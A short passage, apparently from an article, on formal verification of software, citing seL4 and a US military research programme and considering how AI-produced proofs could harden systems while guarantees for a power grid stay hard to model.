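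Engineers had already verified important software before the programme began. Ammann mentions seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a complete formal proof, and a US military research programme that used similar methods to remove exploitable bugs. Both took a great deal of expert labor. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, many computer systems could become much harder to attack. A safety guarantee for a power grid would still require a model of its batteries, the weather and a few million households.
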